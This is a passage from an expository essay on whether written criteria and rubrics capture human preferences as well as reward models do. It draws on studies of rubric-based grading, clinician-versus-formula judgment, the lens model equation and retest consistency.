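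In both methods, a model writes the criteria. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people instead. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as universal basic income. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt.

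In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher rubric score won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons. Rubric scores agreed more with the crowd's average ranking, at 0.75 for the full rubrics and 0.76 for the short ones, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging cancels out many differences between people, so a rubric can predict a crowd's ranking much better than one person's. The similar scores suggest that the extra criteria in the full rubrics added little for these answers.

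This test favoured the rubrics because a language model had rewritten one of the three answers participants compared for each prompt to meet more of the criteria. On the original study's answers, which weren't written to suit the rubrics, agreement with the crowd was only 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the short one, even though participants had seen those answers before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two sets of answers differ too much to compare directly, and that participants vary in how well they can say what they want. They didn't train an unrestricted model on the same choices, so their figures don't show how much of the predictable part of participants' choices the criteria explain.

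### What the unexplained share could contain

The gap between 32 features and a reward model could include qualities like s that people respond to but can't name, as well as several things they can name.

The regression adds up each feature's effect, so it misses interactions between features, even ones that are easy to state, such as "a letter's length should suit its warmth."

The features also leave out the prompt. On Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 points, although 75 per cent of the annotators describe their politics as centre or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that the responses mentioned sustainability where it wasn't relevant, such as when someone wanted an outfit for a formal event. A single weight for sustainability can't represent a preference that depends on the question, but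 "relevant to the question" is an ordinary concept. On HH-RLHF, letting the embeddings of prompts and responses interact raised the embedding model's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, about a fifth of the way to the reward model's 0.789. The average improvement across datasets was less than 0.01.

Movva and colleagues doubt that the embedding captures whether an answer is correct, and suggest that correctness explains part of the gap on HH-RLHF. If so, the method leaves out one of the most familiar concepts people use to judge answers.

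A different kind of reward model can use sparse features without losing accuracy, if it has enough of them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, which computes its reward as a weighted sum of features taken from inside a language model. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong conventional reward model. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features were useful.

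But SARM does not show that a short list of concepts is enough. It has about 65,000 features, with up to 192 active at once, and GPT-4o describes only some of them, after training. The layers that feed the autoencoder also keep learning from human choices, so its features can come to encode whatever predicts those choices. Concept bottleneck reward models, by contrast, fix the names before training.

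Two methods can also miss different things in the same data. Movva and colleagues took ten features from their method and ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI for each of five datasets. When they combined the two lists in a regression, 34 of the 50 features and 21 of the 50 principles still helped to predict choices, so each list covered something the other had missed. On LMArena, for example, none of the principles mentioned formatting or the preference for unsafe answers over refusals.

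So the unexplained third is not an estimate of how much of people's preferences words can't describe. For a better estimate, researchers would have to add better embeddings, interactions and the prompt, and keep adding named features until new ones stopped improving the prediction. If the reward model still consistently predicted choices better after that, it would be better evidence of something unnamed.

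### A label says less than its feature

Even when a feature has a label, the label may describe only part of it. The average fidelity across all features was 0.33, so the judge's marks account for roughly 11 per cent of the variation in a feature's values. Some loss is inevitable, because the marks have only three levels while the features vary by degree. But the standard for keeping a label was low, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 examples and a correction for testing 32 features.

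GPT-5 wrote each label from pairs in the top 5 per cent of the feature's values, so the label may not fit milder cases. SARM has the same problem. GPT-4o labelled one of its features as being about ethical considerations, including privacy and responsible communication, but one of the sentences that activate it invites the user to ask any other questions they have. A developer who increased the weight on this feature to make a model more ethical might also get more polite sign-offs.

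Movva and colleagues showed 47 labels to three outside researchers, who judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. The researchers were rating whether the labels were clear and worth investigating, and a label can be both without fitting its feature well. Movva and colleagues recommend treating labels as a starting point and reading examples with a range of feature values. If a developer copied the labels into a rubric and discarded the features, the rubric could reward something noticeably different from what the features measure.

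### Why the reward model is not a ceiling

The calculation treats the reward model's AUC as the highest anyone could achieve, but a better model might exceed it. Movva and colleagues found almost no gain from a larger model. On Community Alignment, the best 8-billion-parameter model was right 68.7 per cent of the time, and the best 3-billion-parameter model 68.6 per cent. However, both models are small and were trained on the same comparisons. If those comparisons vary too little in some quality, neither model can learn how much people care about it.

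The reward model also pools everyone's choices, so it can't represent differences between people. Most annotators for Community Alignment prefer lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent prefer paragraphs. Letting the weight on this one named feature vary between people improved AUC by up to 1.1 per cent after 16 conversations with each person.

People's choices may also differ from what they would want if they knew more. Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO on a reward model trained on people's comparisons of web pages. The model scored a page with a better layout higher even though some of its buttons were broken. People who choose by appearance presumably still want the buttons to work. A rubric that gave more weight to working buttons would match the reward model less closely but might describe what people want more accurately.

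On LMArena, voters tend to choose an answer to a harmful request over a refusal. A reward model trained on the votes picked the right answer to 8.9 per cent of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Reversing up to 1,000 of the votes raised the safety score to 46.2 per cent without reducing the model's other scores. The voters may have wanted exactly what they chose, and the objection to those choices comes from developers and others who might bear the consequences.

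Part of a reward model's advantage may also come from influences like the position of the stockings. Adding such an influence to a list of named features would make the list predict choices better but describe what people want less accurately.

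## Whether the unexplained part is knowledge or noise

If someone rates a letter 7 on Monday and the same letter 5 on Friday, after a bad night's sleep, no list of its features can predict both ratings. The difference adds to the residual, but it doesn't reflect what the person wants, and a larger vocabulary would not remove it. The residual matters only if it contains something the person would stand by. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1950s by comparing expert judges with simple formulas.

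### Clinicians and models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg then modelled each clinician by fitting a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses.

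Even so, the models were usually more accurate than the clinicians. The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models, and 25 of the 29 models beat the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the models to about 86 patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent of them still beat their clinician.

Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they don't always give the same scores the same rating. These errors are unrelated to the patient and can only make the ratings less accurate. A formula fitted to hundreds of ratings averages out most of these errors, and it always gives the same scores the same rating. It also loses any insight that a weighted sum can't express. The clinicians in this study believed patterns across several scales were important, but their models gained more from consistency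 than they lost by ignoring such patterns.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised the correlation to 0.35, and a model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the noise, so there was less left for the model to remove, and it still left out whatever the clinicians knew that the weighted sum didn't capture.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the judges' weights reflected any expertise. He and Bernard Corrigan had built two kinds of formula for comparison. One used random weights, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against, and the other weighted every cue equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

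| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

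Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than both. Different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. For two uncorrelated cues on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the coded features did.

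This is encouraging for anyone who writes a list of criteria, since rough weights may be good enough if the criteria are the right ones. But in four of the five tasks, the judges had the same information as the formulas, so their residuals could reflect only noise or a different rule for combining the cues, not an unlisted feature like s. The exception was predicting faculty ratings, where the judges were an admissions committee whose files also included letters of recommendation. A good fit doesn't rule out a different combining rule. In the ellipse task, equal weights reached 0.97 even though the true values came from multiplying the features in pairs.

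### Splitting accuracy into two parts

The lens model equation separates what a judge gets right through a weighted sum of the cues from what they get right in some other way:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgments and the truth. To derive the equation, we rescale both to a variance of 1, then fit a weighted sum of the same cues to each. Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and its weighted sum, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judgments and their weighted sum. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high when the judge weighs the cues in roughly the way that predicts the truth.

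Each fit leaves a residual, and C is the correlation between the two residuals. A positive C means that when the truth is higher than the cues predict, the judgment tends to be too. Because a residual is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues, the covariance between truth and judgment is the covariance of the two sums plus that of the two residuals. The standard deviations are Rₑ and Rₛ for the sums and √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²) for the residuals, which gives the two terms of the equation.

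Suppose Rₑ = Rₛ = 0.8 and G = 0.9. If C = 0, then r = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. If C = 0.2, the second term adds 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072, which raises r to 0.648. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is G·Rₑ = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The judge would need a C of 0.4 to match the model.

For the typical clinician in Goldberg's study, C was 0.08. Replacing the clinician with a model gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost about 0.05 from the second term. For the average of all 29 clinicians, C was 0.13, the gain was only about 0.04, and the loss was again about 0.05.

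Random error in a judge's judgments lowers C, so a low C does not prove that the judge knows little beyond the cues. If random error makes up three-quarters of the variance in the judge's residual, C can't exceed 0.5, even if the remaining quarter follows the truth perfectly.

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) covers results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, and the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. In the working paper, the average C was 0.05 and the median was 0. Many laboratory studies did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted it as zero in those cases, which they thought reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data.

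C was higher where judges were more likely to know something that the formula left out. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It was 0.13 when judges had to identify the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that the judges who identified their own cues were using information the investigators had not recorded. Models beat novices by an average of 0.11 but experts by only 0.01. So the claim that formulas improve on people is much weaker for experts, although only 27 of the tasks involved them.

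### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) prompted much of this research, also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A formula might give a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, but someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction.

This knowledge would barely improve average accuracy. If the professor had a broken leg on one Friday in 500, knowing about it would raise the accuracy of the predictions by only 0.2 percentage points. For a doctor, though, the one exception might be a patient who would otherwise die.

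Broken legs are also easy to confirm, and their effect on cinema-going is nearly certain. Most hunches have neither advantage. A judge who overruled the formula for every hunch would bring back the inconsistency the formula removed. The formula omits broken legs because they are rare, not because people lack words for them.

### An audit of doctors' decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether experts use information that is missing from the recorded features. Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's is not enough, because the expert may know something extra and still make worse decisions by using the rest of the information badly. Their test, ExpertTest, works as follows:

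1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
4. Find how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones, splitting ties at random.

If the expert has no useful information beyond the recorded features, luck determines which of two cases with identical features got which prediction. Swapping the two predictions should then improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If the real predictions are more accurate than nearly all the sets produced by random swaps, the expert probably knew something that the features don't record.

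Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The recorded features, which included blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, were the nine used in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time.

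The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients, including 99 per cent of those who needed admission, and were right 55 per cent of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time and would have caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission.

In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 shuffled datasets matched the doctors' real performance. So the doctors had useful information that the score lacked, even though a simple rule based on the score was more accurate overall.

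A doctor talking to a patient might learn whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score does not include. This fact is easy to put into words, so the test can show that a list is incomplete without showing that the missing information is tacit.

Admission itself could also partly explain the result, since patients in hospital may be more likely to get urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes, but note that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment. The method also needs closely matched cases, which are hard to find when each has hundreds of features, as in a text embedding.

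### When there is no outside truth

No outside evidence can show that a reader is wrong about how much they like a letter, the way a patient's bleeding can show that a doctor was wrong. The nearest substitute is the reader's own judgment of the letter on another occasion.

The lens model equation can be adapted by putting a second set of ratings in place of the truth. If the person weighs the cues in the same way and is equally consistent both times, then G = 1 and the two R terms are equal, so

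r = R² + C(1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variance in the ratings that the list explains, r is the correlation between the two sessions, and C is the share of the residual that repeats. Suppose R² is 0.36. If r is also 0.36, C is zero and the whole residual is noise. If r is 0.80, C is about 0.69, so more than two-thirds of the residual is stable.

ExpertTest can be adapted in the same way. Suppose the letter reader rates all eight letters on each of two days. The letters form four pairs that match in warmth and brevity but differ in s. If the reader responds to s consistently, swapping the second day's ratings within any pair will make that day's ratings match the first day's less well. There are 16 possible combinations of swaps, so the real ratings would match best by chance one time in 16, and a convincing test would need more pairs. If the letters in each pair also matched on every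 other quality people can name, a clear result would be evidence of a missing concept.

### How often people repeat their choices

Few preference datasets include repeated judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before 68.0 per cent of the time. Agreement was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

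Retest agreement limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person picks their usual answer to each comparison with probability p, independently each time. They give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68 per cent when p = 0.8. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 80 per cent of the time. If some comparisons are easy and others are close to coin tosses, the limit for the same retest agreement is lower, though never below 68 per cent.

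For strong preferences, the same reasoning puts the limit on accuracy between 74 and 85 per cent. The paper's own model, a weighted sum of about a dozen features that a language model described in words, predicted strong preferences with 72.8 per cent accuracy for people who were not in its training data. That leaves about 1 to 12 points for everything the features miss, including differences between people. But the limit comes from only 46 repeated comparisons, so it could easily be off by several points.

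Random inconsistency in people's choices helps explain why reward models don't predict those choices perfectly. It doesn't explain why named features achieve only about two-thirds of a reward model's gain over guessing, because a reward model can't predict random errors in new choices either.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a much larger retest in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The 404 participants in the analysis completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were least consistent when several features favoured each patient.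 *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study of repeated moral choices, also found less consistency on controversial cases.

A departure rate of 20 per cent corresponds to p = 0.8, the same value as for the comparisons of ChatGPT answers. So people can be this inconsistent even when every feature is named and written in front of them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that annotators' inconsistency pushed ratings in particular directions instead of cancelling out across people. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They take this as evidence that developers are mistaking noise for values. But the removed annotators may also have held different views from the rest, so some of the change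 may reflect real disagreement.

### Preferences people would stand by

People can consistently show a preference they wouldn't endorse. For example, shoppers who favour the right-most stockings may do so every time. Changing the layout between sessions would expose this, and Keswani and colleagues took a similar precaution by randomising the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left. Shuffling doesn't help when the influence comes from the option itself. People may keep choosing an attractive web page with broken buttons until someone tells them about the buttons.

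People can also fail a retest for good reasons. Someone may decide after some thought that a patient's criminal record should not affect who gets a kidney, and then choose differently. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow such changes and ignore those caused by fatigue or inattention. In their data, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Relying on fewer features could mean that a person had settled on a principle or was bored after hundreds of similar choices, and the choices alone can't show which.

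Researchers could show people a pair they had judged inconsistently, along with both answers, and ask which answer they stand by. This question doesn't ask people for the reasons behind their choices, which they often get wrong. The letter reader could answer it without a word for s.

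## Rubrics compared with overall human judgment

Someone who stands by their choice between two answers has made an overall judgment, perhaps without using a list of criteria. A rubric replaces that judgment with several smaller ones and a rule for combining them. In recent tests, how well rubric results match people's overall preferences depends heavily on where the criteria come from.

### From criteria to a score

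Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual arithmetic. A rubric has k criteria, and criterion j has weight wⱼ. A judge model, which is a language model that does the grading, decides whether a response meets each criterion, so cⱼ is 1 or 0. Then

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight is called normalisation. It puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 even when one prompt has seven criteria and another has twenty.

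One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table paraphrases the criteria and shows the weight Gunjal and colleagues gave each type of criterion in training.

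| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 |
| Says what the blood test indicates | 0.3 |

Suppose one response works through the formula and recommends all 780 units. It earns credit for the formula, the data and the blood test, and a lenient judge may also credit the steps, for a total of 2.7 out of 5.3, or 0.51. A second response contains only the advice to give about 150 units, because a full correction at once would be dangerous. It scores 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49, although a doctor would presumably prefer it.

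The judge can avoid this if it doesn't have to add up points. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. But a single rating is less transparent than the sum, since nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

### The case for breaking judgment into parts

People who favour rubrics argue that a single overall score is hard to audit and tends to reward length and polish. With a rubric, a developer can see where a response lost marks. Rubrics also provide a clearer training signal. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15, so a model can learn from the difference even when neither response fully succeeds.

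To test rubrics as rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. Stronger models wrote the criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer. Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, and by up to 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. HealthBench grades answers with physicians' rubrics, so rubric training may have prepared the model for that kind of grading. The science test doesn't have this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

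The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on HealthBench that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reference answer available? | Trained on one overall rating | Trained with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Yes | 31.7% | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped in both cases, but an overall rating with a reference answer did about as well as a rubric without a reference answer. Rubrics that physicians wrote gave 34.8 per cent, close to the 35.9 per cent from rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers. So the model could write useful criteria when given a good answer.

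The weights given to the criteria mattered little. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often do as well as carefully chosen ones. The choice of criteria mattered more. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, worked less well than criteria written for each prompt.

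### One judge, three sources of criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of the criteria matters. They took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets that record which response people preferred. The pairs covered chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Expert annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. They saw only the prompt, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the responses.

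Each judge model chose between the responses without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often each of four of the seven judges picked the response that people had preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
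| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Writing its own rubric raised Gemini-3-Flash's score by less than two points, and using the human rubric raised it by another 27. Sampling more rubrics from the model didn't help, but two criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics were enough for a score of 75.4 per cent.

People also did worse with the generated rubrics. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92 per cent of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61 per cent with Gemini's. Zhang and colleagues did not report a result for annotators working without a rubric, so this test can't show whether human rubrics improve on unaided judgment.

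In one prompt, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases". No short program can do this. The human rubric requires a response to acknowledge this limit, specify which queries it covers, and include code for those. The generated rubric requires the code to handle "all the cases" and adds requirements the user didn't set, such as using a particular software library. It therefore favours a partial converter presented as complete over a response that explains the limits and covers a stated subset.

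The missing criterion was feasibility, an ordinary concept that the model surely has. The model didn't identify it as relevant here, much as Bond, Carlson and Keeney's students overlooked some of their own objectives. In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the generated one checks the arithmetic of an answer that assumes 3 per cent.

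The size of the gap is weak evidence about preferences in general, because Zhang and colleagues selected hard pairs. They kept a pair only if it met at least one condition: the instruction was complex, the rejected response had misleading surface appeal, or judge models made several errors when reasoning about the pair. Surface appeal meant that the rejected response was at least one and a half times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. This selection made low scores likely for judges without good criteria. DeepSeek scored 38.8 per cent, well below chance, which suggests that surface cues misled it.

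The human rubrics were also selective. Two annotators wrote criteria independently, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping the consensus criteria and removing any that were subjective or ambiguous. The final rubrics therefore covered only the aspects of quality that experts could agree to write down. Those were enough to settle most of these pairs, but they might leave out much of what makes people prefer one poem to another. Zhang and colleagues warn that yes-or-no criteria may be poorly suited to creative writing.

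### Criteria mined from people's choices

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, replied that models can produce much better criteria if they start from comparisons. When a model sees only a prompt, they argue, it describes what a good response looks like and lists qualities such as clarity, which both responses may have. A useful criterion has to separate two responses that are close in quality. Their method works as follows:

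1. A language model reads a prompt with its preferred and rejected responses, and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred one meets better. The method adds these to a shared bank and merges near-duplicates.
2. For each comparison, a judge marks both responses on criterion i and says which is better on it. The method turns this into a number zᵢ from −1.25 to 1.25, which is positive when the preferred response does better.
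3. A small network reads the prompt's words and gives each criterion a relevance αᵢ, which is zero for most of them. Each criterion also has a weight wᵢ, the same for all prompts. Training adjusts α and w to increase the margin F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + …
4. The method collects pairs with a negative or small margin. For each, a language model writes a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one in some important way. These hard cases then go back to step 1 to produce more criteria.
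5. The method removes redundant criteria and those that do little work, and repeats the cycle for three rounds in all.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry penalty, with F as the gap between two scores. The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. To judge a new pair, the method chooses six criteria from the prompt alone.

Sun and colleagues trained the method on about 36,600 comparisons and tested it on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge was right 55.2 per cent of the time without a rubric, 59.0 per cent with its own rubric, 82.8 per cent with the mined criteria and 83.1 per cent with the human rubrics. Replacing the judge's own rubric with the mined criteria cut the gap to human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. Four other judges also did far better with the same mined criteria than with their own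 rubrics.

GPT-OSS-120B had written both the rubrics that failed and the criteria that worked, so its vocabulary was already sufficient. People's choices added evidence, which prompting had not supplied, of the distinctions people care about. Some of this evidence shaped the wording of the criteria, and accuracy fell to 73.5 per cent when the researchers instead asked the model what makes a good response. The evidence also helped determine which criteria to trust for each prompt, since giving the six chosen criteria equal weight lowered accuracy to 64.3 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues did not need weights because each of their criteria was written for a single prompt, whereas most criteria in a shared bank are irrelevant to any given prompt.

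The method assumes that a fairly small vocabulary of recurring concepts, such as factuality, completeness and safety, is enough to separate good responses from bad ones. The results partly support this. The bank held 1,024 criteria, but only 86 were active after the last round, and using a single criterion per prompt still gave 81.5 per cent. But one criterion states the formula for the chance of hitting exactly two shots out of four, which will rarely be useful again.

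The gain may be less general than it looks. On three other benchmarks, the same judge averaged 87.2 per cent with the mined criteria and 87.0 without them. The training comparisons also came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the bank could still reflect the habits of the people who labelled that dataset. Because many of RubricBench's rejected responses are too long, criteria against unrequested material may do unusually well there. It would help to know how often always picking the shorter response would be right on RubricBench.

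The mined criteria remained weakest relative to human rubrics on safety, at 83.8 per cent against 92.5. RubricBench has only about 80 safety pairs, so the difference is seven pairs, but other tests also found a weakness on safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, the mined criteria lowered the judge's accuracy from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent. This is probably partly because HelpSteer3 contains few refusals, so only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety.

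### The pairs that human rubrics get wrong

Even with human rubrics, Gemini-3-Flash as judge disagreed with the recorded preference in about 15 per cent of pairs. On the sample of 100 pairs, it made 17 errors with the human rubrics and people made 8, so roughly half of its errors seem to come from how it applied the criteria.

Zhang and colleagues give examples in which the judge, like Ryle's chess player, could recite a rule but did not apply it. One rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that a response did not meet this requirement, but chose it anyway because it diagnosed the problem better. Another rubric required the name of a real professional quarterback. Neither response gave one, and the judge picked the response that met more of the remaining criteria.

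Some errors occur because the rubric doesn't separate the two responses. Two responses to an ambiguous question about hydration met every criterion, so the judge made up another criterion to break the tie. Both responses were in the same cell, in the terms used earlier for finite lists. People's inconsistency also limits accuracy, but RubricBench has no repeated judgments from which to measure the effect.

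Comparing the two sources of criteria pair by pair, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, helps show whether better criteria could explain the remaining pairs.

| | Mined criteria right | Mined criteria wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human rubric right** | 798 | 155 |
| **Human rubric wrong** | 152 | 42 |

The mined criteria were right on 152 of the 194 pairs where human rubrics failed (78 per cent), compared with 84 per cent of the pairs where human rubrics succeeded. Other written criteria could therefore capture most of what the human rubrics missed.

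The human rubrics and the mined criteria reached almost the same accuracy but did not cover the same things. For example, one user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, which led to the wrong choice, a long reply with extra topics. The mined criteria included sticking to the request. But when a student wanted a self-introduction polished, the mined criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, and only the human rubric included whether the response had returned a revised text.

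Of the 42 pairs that both got wrong, Sun and colleagues attributed 19 to criteria that the judge couldn't apply reliably, such as checking a chemistry calculation, and 5 to probable mistakes in the recorded preferences. In the other 18, the preference reflected taste, and there was no criterion that anyone could verify. Those 18 pairs are 1.6 per cent of the benchmark, but the filtering makes that figure a poor guide to how often preferences depend on taste elsewhere.

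### How finely to divide a criterion

Rubric writers usually follow the rule that each criterion should test one thing. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, warn that taking this rule literally weakens the signal, and recommend that each criterion test the smallest unit that is still meaningful. Their advice comes from experience, and they report no experiment that varies how finely criteria are split.

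The bicarbonate rubric shows how the problem could arise. Suppose its writer splits the formula criterion into three, one each for the blood-test value, the patient's weight and the constant 0.3, and gives each a weight of 1. The response that recommends all 780 units now scores 4.7 out of 7.3, or 0.64, up from 0.51, and the safer response falls from 0.49 to 0.36. This is because the rubric now counts one correct calculation three times, though it leads to the wrong dose.

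Finer criteria can still help when a concept is too vague to apply. A criterion in one of Mehta and colleagues' rubrics required a poet to avoid alliteration, but the judge objected to the phrase "his heart". The writers fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. They test criteria by editing a response so that the correct verdict changes, then checking that the judge's verdict changes too.

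Yes-or-no criteria also cannot distinguish between responses that meet all of them. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that rubrics separate poor responses from acceptable ones better than they separate good from excellent ones. They cite JudgmentBench, a test on expert legal tasks, in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, while overall comparisons between pairs of responses had a correlation of 0.908.

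### Fiction, essays and design

The most extensive evidence on creative work comes from Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million existing human judgments, such as prizes, acceptances and votes, in seven fields: mathematics, software, law, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour. They trained three kinds of model to predict these judgments. The first used only measurements that a program can compute, the second added criteria that a language model can grade, and the third also used the text itself.

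In software, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria and programs accounted for at least 85 per cent of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review they accounted for 61 to 85 per cent. Individual tasks varied more, with up to 26 per cent unaccounted for in mathematics and 28 per cent in software.

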